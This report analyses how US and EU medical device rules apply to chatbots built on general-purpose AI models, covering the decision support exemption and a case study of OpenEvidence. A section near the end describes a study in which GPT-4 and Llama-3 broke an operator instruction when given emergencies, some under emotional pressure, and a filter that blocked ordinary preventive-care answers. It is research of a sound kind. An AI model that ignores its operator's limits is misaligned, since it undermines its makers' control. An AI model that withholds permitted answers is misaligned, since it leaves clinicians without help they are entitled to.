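# Applying medical device software rules to applications built on general-purpose AI models

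## What a model wrapper is and how medical device software is assured

A model wrapper is an application whose main function comes from a foundation model that another company supplies. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The wrapper's maker writes instructions for the model, connects it to documents and other software, filters its output and builds the user interface. Most wrappers have nothing to do with medicine, but some give possible diagnoses or advice on whether to see a doctor. Software with such a purpose can legally be a medical device, whatever technology it uses.

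Regulators and standards committees wrote most of the rules for medical device software before language models were in wide use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies these rules. In the European Union, much of the work falls to notified bodies, private organisations that member states designate to certify devices. Both systems place most of the responsibility on the manufacturer, the company legally responsible for the device. For a wrapper, the manufacturer is usually the firm that built the application, while the model that does most of the processing belongs to another company.

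FDA has been asking publicly since 2024 whether the rules are adequate for this arrangement. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, FDA asked outside experts how to monitor a device that queries "external consumer-grade AI services that are not themselves medical devices".

### Inside a wrapper

A hypothetical messaging assistant for a clinic serves as an example. Patients write to the clinic through its website, and the assistant sorts each message into self-care, appointment or emergency and drafts a short reply to match. It uses a hosted model, which is a foundation model that runs on its supplier's servers and is accessed over the internet.

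Suppose a patient writes on a Sunday evening that her calf has been sore since Friday and now feels hot. Her message, the user input, is free text, so she can include or omit anything. Before passing it to the model, the application attaches a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the patient never sees. Here the instructions are to choose one of the three labels, to prefer the more urgent one when in doubt, and never to suggest a drug dose. The application then searches the clinic's triage protocols for passages about leg pain and attaches these retrieved documents too, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) lists retrieval and tools among the infrastructure that practical uses often need in addition to the model.

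The application sends the whole bundle to the supplier's servers, where the hosted model generates an answer. Output filters then check the answer. A filter may be a few lines of ordinary code that confirm the label is one of the three permitted, a rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse, or a second model that looks for dosing advice. If the answer passes, the assistant may use tools, which are functions in other software that the model can trigger, such as booking a slot or paging the nurse on call. Finally, the patient reads the reply in the interface, where a nurse may have seen it first.

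| Part | What the manufacturer controls | What the model supplier controls |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The form, its length limit, who can log in | The kinds and length of input the model accepts |
| System prompt | The wording | How closely the model follows it |
| Retrieved documents | The collection and the search method | How the model uses the passages |
| Hosted model | The choice of model and a few settings | Training, architecture, versions, refusals |
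| Output filters | The checks in its own software | Any filtering on the supplier's servers |
| Tools | Which functions the model may trigger | How reliably the model picks the right one |
| Interface | All of it | Nothing |

The manufacturer makes a decision in every row, but the supplier also influences nearly all of them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of a discussion paper that FDA published in August 2026, lists refusal behaviour, content policies, output formatting and version control among the things a third party's model may influence. The system prompt is the clearest case. The manufacturer can write "prefer the more urgent label" and test that the model complies, but that compliance depends on training that the manufacturer did not do. A new model version could follow the same instruction less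 strictly, even if the manufacturer has edited nothing.

### The chain of assurance

Regulators rely on a series of steps to establish that software is safe. The manufacturer carries out most of these steps itself, and someone else later checks its work.

Assurance starts with intended use, the purpose that a manufacturer gives its product (European law says "intended purpose"). FDA determines it from the company's labelling and advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer therefore does not settle whether a product is a medical device. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (Armoundas and Singh, 2026) notes that OpenAI has stated ChatGPT is not a medical device, but that in both the US and the EU a product's claims and function decide the question. The manufacturer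 writes the statement of intended use, but FDA or a notified body can reject it.

That purpose determines whether the product is a device. The US definition covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, but Congress has excluded some software, including tools for clinic administration, general healthy living and certain kinds of decision support for clinicians. Software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device is called software as a medical device, or SaMD, a definition that FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* takes from an international forum of regulators. For some products that are legally devices, FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low. The agency calls this enforcement discretion, and it can apply to health reminders for people with chronic disease.

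The company usually decides for itself whether its software is a device, and no one checks that decision before sale, though FDA may disagree afterwards. The messaging assistant would probably count as a device, because FDA directs its oversight at software that gives patients diagnosis or treatment recommendations specific to them, and telling a woman to go to the emergency department about her calf is hard to describe as anything else. An assistant that only separated billing questions from requests for a doctor's letter would count as clinic administration.

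In the US, FDA then assigns each device to one of three risk classes. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale. Low- to moderate-risk devices usually go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer files a De Novo request instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The 510(k) route may be difficult for wrappers because FDA thought in 2024 that a generative device would likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a non-generative predicate, even with the same intended use, and a device that raises different questions is not substantially equivalent. In Europe, a device's risk class determines whether a notified body must be involved, and the classification rule for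 software puts most medical AI in classes that require one.

The quality system is the set of procedures a firm follows to design products, buy parts, handle complaints and correct mistakes. ISO 13485 is the device industry's international standard for it. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, the agency's own rule has incorporated the 2016 edition of that standard since 2 February 2026 and now specifically requires risk management. FDA inspectors check compliance, and notified bodies audit quality systems in Europe. The US rule applies to manufacturers of finished devices. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model does not ordinarily make one, so an inspector would visit the firm that makes the messaging assistant but would have no equivalent reason to visit its model supplier.

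Two further standards govern the work on the product itself. IEC 62304 covers the software lifecycle, in which the manufacturer specifies what the software must do, designs it, tests it against the specification and controls later versions, with stricter demands where a failure could do more harm. ISO 14971 covers risk management, in which the manufacturer identifies how the product could hurt someone, estimates the risk and adds controls. NSF, a testing and certification organisation, stresses in *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning* that the manufacturer must verify both that each control is in place and that it works. NSF also identifies a gap in IEC 62304, which does not cover the software developers use to train a model, because that software never becomes part of the device. The manufacturer keeps the files under both standards, and FDA's reviewers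 and inspectors, or a notified body, examine them later.

If a device needs FDA review, the manufacturer must also produce evidence of its performance before selling it. FDA's reviewers assess whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective or, for a 510(k), as safe and effective as the predicate. For the messaging assistant, the main evidence might be a test on several thousand old messages that experienced nurses have already sorted, with a count of the emergencies that the software labelled as self-care.

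After a device is sold, its manufacturer must report certain harms and malfunctions to FDA, report corrections and removals, and assess every change it makes to the product. It can record a small change in its own files, but a significant one may need a new submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can reduce the need for new submissions because FDA authorises a list of future changes in advance, together with the tests each must pass. FDA has not settled which changes to generative devices should need a new submission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change is released.

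### What the chain takes for granted

All this works only if the product has a bounded purpose, someone can write down what it must do and test whether it does it, the version on sale is the version that was tested, and the manufacturer knows the product's components or can examine them. For most device software, these conditions have held well enough that nobody needed to spell them out.

A foundation model has no bounded purpose, so the wrapper has to supply one. FDA gives the example of an app that looks up known interactions between a herb and a drug, which today falls under enforcement discretion. If the app used a generative model for the same stated purpose, without enough control it might start directing patients to a different combination, which is treatment advice. A tool that summarises a consultation can also exceed its purpose by adding a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. Good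 design can keep some outputs within bounds. The messaging assistant's label can take only three values, because ordinary code rejects everything else, but its drafted reply has no such limit and can contradict the label.

Inputs are also hard to specify and test. A conventional symptom checker asks fixed questions, so a tester can in principle follow every branch, but patients' free text has no list of branches to follow. FDA called it "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" and noted that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response. The manufacturer can test a sample, and plenty of sound medical evidence comes from samples. But it then has to argue that the sample represents what patients will actually write, including messages that mention the alarming symptom only in the last line, and this gets harder as the product's purpose gets broader.

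The assumption of a fixed version combines two separate requirements. FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. As of November 2024 the agency had not authorised any AI device with an unlocked model. A hosted model can break the second condition whenever its supplier replaces or adjusts it. It can break the first even if the supplier changes nothing. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (2025) notes that outputs are not deterministic even when the *temperature*, the setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of words, is zero. A contract that freezes the version would therefore deal with replacement but would not guarantee that the same message about the same calf gets the same label twice.

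The assumption that manufacturers know their software's components has been under strain the longest. Manufacturers have put bought-in operating systems and databases into devices for decades. In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, FDA accepts that a manufacturer who does this gives up control of the software's lifecycle but "still bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device. This is an imperfect precedent for wrappers. Unlike a database, the bought-in model in a wrapper makes the medical judgement, such as whether a sore calf is an emergency, and the manufacturer may be unable to learn how the supplier trained it or on what data.

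*Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* adds that device rules apply to all of a model's development, including the years before anyone adapted it to medicine, and that developers of general-purpose models most likely did not follow them. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, a legal analysis of the European rules, argues that the general capabilities of such models conflict with the established approach to risk management, even after a company has specialised the model for a medical task.

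Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA's position so far is that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model by itself. That is reasonable, since the finished device is what affects patients. Testing must therefore make up for what the manufacturer cannot find out about the model, but free text has already weakened the evidence that testing can provide.

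### How many devices, and how many wrappers

FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries as of its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that 1,230 of them are in radiology and 1,553 came through the 510(k) route. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that none of the authorised devices was generative, which seems inconsistent with the clearance of UpDoc, an insulin app with a language model at its front end.

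Wrappers have reached the public without going through that list. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, searched app stores and the web in November 2024 and listed 16 health applications built on language models that were on the market or close to it. None had approval as a medical device in the EU or the US. The 16 were a selection, and at least one, a tool for clinical notes, may not have needed approval. Others plainly had a medical purpose. Health Tracker: BP Monitor offered an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4. By June 2024 the app had an estimated five million downloads or more, though nobody knows how many of those users opened the chatbot. When the researchers described chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight, the chatbot suggested jet lag and missed the possibility of a clot in the lung.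 A newer model might well catch the clot, but switching to one would not make the app an authorised device.

Established companies have mostly kept to uses that they believe fall outside FDA review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that companies are choosing administrative work until the agency clarifies its requirements. In 2024, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter products. The feature analyses users' data and offers personalised wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it did not need a premarket submission.

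## FDA's decision support exemption applied to chatbots for clinicians

A company can also stay outside FDA review by offering its medical chatbot to clinicians instead of patients. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about care. Congress removed some CDS from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it.

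A software function is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria, which FDA numbers in this order:

1. The function does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can concern a patient or come from general sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
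3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about how to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

The exemption applies to individual functions, so one product can contain both exempt functions and device functions. It does not cover software that would belong in FDA's highest risk class. After a public comment period, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can also end the exemption for a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

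None of the criteria depends on whether the software uses AI or on who built the model. The consultancy Innolitics publishes transcripts of FDA's 2022 guidance (*FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*) and of the 6 January 2026 version, as FDA re-issued it with a small correction on 29 January (*2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026). The current text mentions AI once, in a list of methods that software might use. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA announced the document as AI policy but left open how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. Readers have to infer the answer from the general wording and from FDA's dozens of examples, nearly all of which describe software with a single narrow task.

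### How OpenEvidence describes its purpose

OpenEvidence makes a free chatbot that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) built the chatbot into its electronic health record in March 2026 and reports that more than half of its clinicians now use it for decision support (UTMB, 2026).

OpenEvidence describes its product quite differently in its terms of use and its App Store listing. In the terms, dated May 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) offers the service for "educational and informational purposes only" and says it is "in no way intended to serve as a diagnostic service or platform". In the listing, the company presents the product as "Clinical Decision Support for Healthcare Professionals", promises "accurate and efficient answers at the point of care", and quotes a cardiologist who praises its "very specific answers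 about specific medical fact patterns in a patient case".

FDA can consider both documents, as well as the product's design. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) includes a photograph of the homepage, which shows three buttons. "Write a Prior Auth Letter" produces a letter asking an insurer to approve a treatment, which is administrative work. "Research a Topic" sounds like a literature search. "Construct a Workup" offers to plan the tests that would find the cause of a patient's symptoms, which is hard to see as purely educational. A function does not have to be purely educational to qualify for the exemption, which allows recommendations about individual patients as long as the function meets the four criteria. The wording in the terms of use therefore does little to help the company, whether or not the function meets those criteria.

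### Patient data and published evidence

A chatbot easily meets the first two criteria when a clinician asks about the results of blood thinner trials in people over 80. The input is text, and the chatbot searches peer-reviewed studies, which the statute gives as an example of medical information.

Patient data are harder to classify. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) describes a version launched in December 2026 that combines the literature with data from the patient's record, such as blood pressure trends over several years. Six months after launch, more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, drew on the record. Software that analyses a "pattern" fails the first criterion, and a trend could count as one because FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. But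 under the 2026 text, vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern by themselves. The first criterion therefore probably allows blood pressure readings from a dozen appointments but not a week of near-continuous readings from a wearable sensor.

FDA admits that there is a continuum between the two, and its examples of each are similar. Software that suggests several options for intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry is exempt. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is a device. A doctor could type either set of results into the same chatbot. Images are simpler because FDA treats any image, even a phone snapshot of a rash, as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A chatbot that interprets uploaded photographs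 for that purpose therefore has at least one device function.

The second criterion also limits what the chatbot can use as general medical knowledge. FDA expects this information to be independently verified and to come from sources the medical community widely recognises, such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed papers. A retrieved journal article easily qualifies, but information the model learned in training may not. The manufacturer's strongest argument is that every medical statement in an answer is based on a retrieved document.

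### One recommendation or several

The third criterion requires the user to be a health care professional, which FDA defines to include nurses, pharmacists and others with a licence or certificate to provide care. OpenEvidence asks users for a National Provider Identifier, the number that identifies US clinicians. The company also has a project with Apple on what makes consumers trust AI answers about health, according to Parduhn (2026) in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*. If a consumer app recommends treatment to its users, this exemption cannot cover it, though other FDA policies might.

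The criterion also restricts the form of the answer. FDA accepts software that informs a clinician's judgement but not software that gives a specific output or directive. Under the 2022 guidance, software could give a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a single answer, a risk score, or a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. FDA's concern was automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, which it considered more likely when a clinician sees one answer instead of a list. Developers found the rule hard to apply because it seemed to require several options even where good practice allowed only one.

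In January 2026 FDA maintained that a single recommendation fails the third criterion, but said it does not intend to enforce device requirements if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the function meets the criteria in every other respect. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. FDA also removed the passage on risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe that developers get the same result as under a wider reading of the criterion, except that FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

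This policy suits a narrow tool better than a chatbot. As Covington notes, FDA does not define how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The maker of an antibiotic selector knows which inputs the tool takes, so it can at least ask specialists to review the recommendations in advance. A chatbot's maker cannot do the same because it does not know what clinicians will ask. When the chatbot names only one diagnosis, the maker is relying on the model to judge that the others are highly improbable. If that judgement is wrong, FDA's discretion no longer covers the answer. A cautious maker would have the chatbot offer alternatives every time, which is roughly what FDA required in 2022.

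### Urgent decisions

In the 2022 guidance, one condition of the third criterion was that the software "is not intended to support time-critical decision-making". FDA deleted that line on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger found one remaining reference to time-critical use in the same passage, and the correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference.

The deletion made little practical difference. Under the fourth criterion, FDA still excludes software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The 2022 text already contained the same sentence under that criterion, although Covington describes the limit as new there. FDA's examples of devices still include software that detects stroke or sepsis from a patient's information and raises an alarm. FDA says this software fails the third or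 fourth criterion.

It remains unclear how urgent a decision can be before software that supports it no longer qualifies for the exemption. FDA treats software that predicts cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours as a device, but not software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. OpenEvidence's phrase "at the point of care" could describe either a routine appointment or a resuscitation room. *MMS Corporate Supporter*, a sponsor page from the Massachusetts Medical Society, describes clinicians using the product for "high-stakes clinical decisions". Such decisions are not always urgent, and a cancer specialist may have a week to choose a drug. But an emergency doctor can use the same chatbot beside a patient whose blood pressure is falling, and the description of its purpose does not exclude that use.

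### Whether a clinician can check the basis

Independent review is the hardest criterion for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that developers tell the clinician four things: the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients; the input it needs; how the algorithm was built and validated, including the data used and the results of clinical studies; and relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing. A developer can use another approach if it also makes independent review possible.

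In its January 2026 revision, FDA relaxed its recommendations for explaining the algorithm. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" behind a recommendation, but it now asks for a summary of the "general approach", in as much detail as suits the user. It also replaced its request for background on the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the datasets and the validation with a request for background on the "underlying sources" that doesn't overload the reader. These changes help literature chatbots, which can show their sources far more easily than their logic. FDA still recommends describing the data and the validation, but a wrapper's manufacturer may be able to supply only the validation.

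How the exemption applies to a chatbot depends heavily on whether "basis" means the evidence that justifies a recommendation or the process by which the software arrived at it. In older software that applies a guideline, these are the same because the code implements the guideline's rules. A language model, however, might recommend the right drug and cite a trial that supports it, but have produced the recommendation mainly from what it learned in training.

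FDA's examples partly support both meanings. A tool for kidney failure passes partly because it shows how the patient's information matches the criteria in a guideline, which is a justification. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the clinician cannot learn which variables most influenced the recommendation, which concerns the process. If the statute required an account of the process, probably no current language model could qualify. The justification reading fits the statute's purpose better, because a doctor who can confirm a claim in the original trial does not have to rely primarily on the chatbot, however it composed the sentence. Under this reading, the exemption depends heavily on the quality of the citations.

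A list of references is not enough to qualify for the exemption. FDA compares two tools that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. The cancer drug tool qualifies because it explains how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each and shows which ones best match the patient. The depression tool does not qualify because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. OpenEvidence has become more like the cancer drug tool. It has content agreements with two leading journals, and *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a feature that rates the quality of medical literature under GRADE, a widely used framework for assessing evidence. These ratings are also AI-generated, so a careful clinician would have to check some of them too.

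General chatbots do not always provide references. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, researchers asked nine of them for information about surgery. Four gave no references at first, but all nine did when the prompt requested them. A wrapper can include that request in its system prompt, but this does not guarantee that a reference supports the sentence it follows.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports a direct test of this, in which models backed their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations from sources and another language model judged whether each quotation supported its claim. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims that had them. Most of the remaining claims were partially supported, and quotations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim were rare. One fault the researchers name is "causal upgrade", in which a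 model turns an association into a cause. The percentages leave out claims with no valid quotation, so the share of all claims with full support could be lower. The judging model agreed substantially with two other models that the researchers tried as judges, so the general pattern is believable, though the exact percentages may not be.

These numbers weaken the case for the exemption less than they seem to. The statute requires the software to enable review, and a clinician who reads a quotation that only partly supports a claim can notice the mismatch. An unsupported claim with no quotation would be harder to catch. But a quotation beside every sentence makes an answer look verified, so fewer people may read closely.

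A quotation also can't show a clinician what the search missed. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions drawn partly from systematic reviews. On questions first answered incorrectly, supplying the abstract of the correct source raised accuracy to 79%. Supplying the top three abstracts from a search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, raised it only to 23%. Newer models may search better, but a clinician who checks three real, relevant papers still can't tell that a fourth would have changed the answer. This is why FDA's cancer example includes an account of how the software selected its studies.

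Retrieved documents may also contribute less to an answer than their prominence on the screen suggests. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* compared a general chatbot with two products that retrieve medical documents. Overall, the three did not differ substantially in how often they gave correct or plausible diagnoses, although OpenEvidence ranked the correct diagnosis first somewhat more often. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that a model may not reliably use suitable documents even after retrieving them.

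Citations don't show how a chatbot reached its answer, and the reasoning that some chatbots display may not either, because it is more text from the same model. Clinicians can still evaluate that reasoning as an argument. If the chatbot writes that it avoided a drug because the patient's kidney function is poor, the doctor can look up the kidney result and the drug's label. Displayed reasoning helps to satisfy the fourth criterion mainly when each step points to something the clinician can verify.

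All of this assumes that clinicians check the chatbot's answers. FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion, without the sentence about single answers, and the only research it cites there is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The exemption depends on clinicians being able to read the literature, but people use a literature chatbot largely to avoid reading it. A maker could reply that the law requires only an opportunity to review, and that readers skipping footnotes is not treated as a reason to regulate textbooks. FDA notes that developers may need usability testing to determine whether their design meets the criterion. A good test would insert a few unsupported claims into otherwise sound answers and count how many of them clinicians catch in the time they normally have.

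### Free text and intended use

There is a broader argument that no general chatbot can qualify for the exemption, however good its citations. Every function must meet all four criteria, and a chatbot that accepts any text and can return any text has no finite list of functions to assess. A clinician can paste in five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a monitor and ask whether the rhythm is abnormal, describe a patient who may be having a stroke, or ask for the one drug to give now. FDA lists the first as a device function and also treats software for urgent decisions as a device. If a product can do these things on request, its maker can hardly claim that they are not among its functions.

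Defenders of the exemption can point to the word "intended" and argue that the maker's claims and design define the product, rather than what users type into it. A doctor who looks up the treatment for stroke in a textbook during an emergency does not turn the publisher into a device manufacturer. The law supports much of this argument, although JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that functionality can also bring software under FDA oversight.

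The reply works well for incidental questions but is weaker for uses that the maker advertises or builds a button for. The comparison with a textbook is also limited because a textbook does not compose an answer about a particular patient. A maker can strengthen its case for the exemption with ordinary code that rejects images and long series of measurements, or with an interface that always shows more than one option. A system prompt that tells the model to stay within the exemption is a less certain control, and researchers have tested how well models follow such prompts.

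### When a function is a device

A function that fails a criterion is a device with all the usual obligations, unless an enforcement policy covers it. How much evidence it should need depends on what could go wrong. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes FDA, published a scheme that sorts software as a medical device into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the software's information is to the decision.

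| Patient's condition | Information to treat or diagnose | Information that drives clinical management | Information that informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information "drives" management when it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" it when it only sets out options or gathers relevant facts. A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. These categories are separate from FDA's three risk classes and do not determine which premarket route a device takes.

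A family doctor might use "Research a Topic" to ask which drugs to consider when a first drug has not controlled a patient's high blood pressure. The answer informs the doctor's choice of drug for a serious condition, one that can do lasting damage over the years, so this use falls in category I. FDA would probably exempt this function anyway. An emergency doctor might use "Construct a Workup" for a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness. The answer guides the next tests in a critical condition, so this use falls in category III. If the chatbot also named the diagnosis and the doctor acted on it immediately, the use would fall in category IV. Using the same button for a patient who has had mild knee pain for months would fall in category I.

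The forum assigns software that covers several conditions to the highest category its stated purpose reaches. If the conditions aren't limited, "Research a Topic" would be category II and "Construct a Workup" category III. A maker could lower both categories by restricting the stated purpose to non-urgent care, which would also help with independent review, provided the product's design and advertising matched the restriction.

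FDA has gradually moved away from this scheme. Its 2019 draft guidance on decision support used the distinction between driving and informing, but Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) reports that the agency dropped it in the 2022 version. The categories remained in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*, a 2017 guidance that FDA adopted from the forum. It recommended three kinds of evidence: that the software's output has a valid link to the medical condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. It also placed more importance on independent review of the evidence for software in the higher categories. For "Construct a Workup", published research could supply much of the first kind of evidence. The second would be the hardest to supply because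 doctors can type anything as input.

Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that FDA withdrew the clinical evaluation document on 7 January 2026, a day after revising the decision support guidance. The 29 January re-issue of the decision support guidance still lists the withdrawn document among FDA's existing policies, with a link to the forum's own copy, and refers readers to the 2014 categories. Manufacturers can keep using the forum's method, but FDA no longer recommends it in a guidance of its own. In August 2026, the agency proposed a different risk grid for generative devices.

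## An experiment on keeping a general model within a stated purpose

The simplest way to keep a chatbot within the decision support exemption is to tell the model what the exemption allows. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether this works in a 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, which gives results for a single instruction. The journal version, "Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output", published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025, also covers instructions with several examples.

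### The test and its results

The researchers used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Every conversation began with the same instruction, which told the model that it was a decision support tool in an outpatient clinic and that FDA had not authorised it because it did not meet the criteria for a device. To keep that status, the model could only provide information that supported a health care professional's decisions, and it could not replace or direct that professional's judgement. The instruction's example of a breach was a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in a severe illness where time was short.

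These rules follow FDA's 2022 explanation of the exemption's third criterion. The instruction did not include the fourth criterion, which requires that the clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation.

The researchers then asked the model for advice on preventive care for a hypothetical patient, and next about an emergency. The five emergencies were cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke and opioid overdose. Finally, the researchers used emotional pressure to try to get the model to help. They ran each scenario five times on each model, so each percentage in the table is based on 25 answers.

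| Request | GPT-4 answers that broke the instruction | Llama-3 answers that broke the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, with emotional pressure | 80% | 36% |

GPT-4 followed the instruction in every answer about preventive care but broke it in every answer to the first emergency request. Both models broke the instruction without being pressured, and they did so less often after the pressure than before it.

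Llama-3 was recorded as giving no device-like advice on preventive care, but in four of the 25 runs such advice appeared on the screen before an apology saying it could not help replaced it. Apparently a filter checked the text after the model had produced it. The filter enforced the rules where the instruction had failed, but a doctor with an ordinary question about prevention would have received no answer.

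Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. That seems inconsistent with their table of selected recommendations, where Llama-3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose is to give aspirin. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. The legal result doesn't depend on this, because even medically correct output can make software a device.

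Some of the advice that broke the rules was what a patient would need. For the overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. To comply, it would have had to withhold that advice. The percentages therefore measure how often the models broke a rule, not how often they would have harmed someone. The researchers also point out that FDA has no category for software that helps bystanders. The exemption covers only professionals, although members of the public routinely give naloxone and perform CPR.

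FDA's 2026 guidance would change the legal analysis of these answers only slightly. Its new policy on single recommendations might cover recommending naloxone for an overdose, but the emergency answers would still count as device output because they support urgent decisions.

The experiment is a fairly weak test of what a wrapper maker could do. The researchers opened a new chat or browser window for each scenario, so they seem to have typed the instruction as an ordinary message. A wrapper maker could put it in the system prompt, block some topics with ordinary code and filter the answers. But better wording alone may not help much. In an interview in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman reports that the models still gave device-like answers even when the instructions included one or several examples of acceptable responses. He calls for better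 methods of constraining output, like those developers already use to stop models from infringing copyright.

### Whose intention counts

A model has no intended use of its own in law. *Meaning of intended uses* (FDA regulation 21 CFR 801.4, eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. FDA can consider the product's claims and design, as well as whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose not mentioned in its labelling or advertising.

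The design of conventional software is good evidence of its maker's intent. If a program calculates insulin doses, somebody decided that it should and wrote the code. But a wrapper maker gets the ability to suggest a diagnosis along with the model, whether or not it wants that ability. The experiment suggests that a written instruction removes only part of the ability, so FDA has to decide how much the maker's failure to remove the rest shows about its intent.

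A model supplier that disclaims medical use is in the strongest position. FDA wrote in 2024 that developers generally do not intend current foundation models for use as devices. Under the regulation, a seller that intends a product for different uses from those its supplier intended must provide labelling for the new uses. This provision concerns resold products, so it fits a wrapper imperfectly, but by the same logic the firm that gives a general model a medical purpose is responsible for that purpose.

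The supplier's knowledge of its users weakens its defence that it did not intend a medical use. OpenAI, for example, has published an estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health. Under the regulation, such knowledge can be evidence of intent but is not conclusive. If it were, FDA could regulate every search engine as a medical device. The defence is much weaker once the supplier builds a separate product for health questions.

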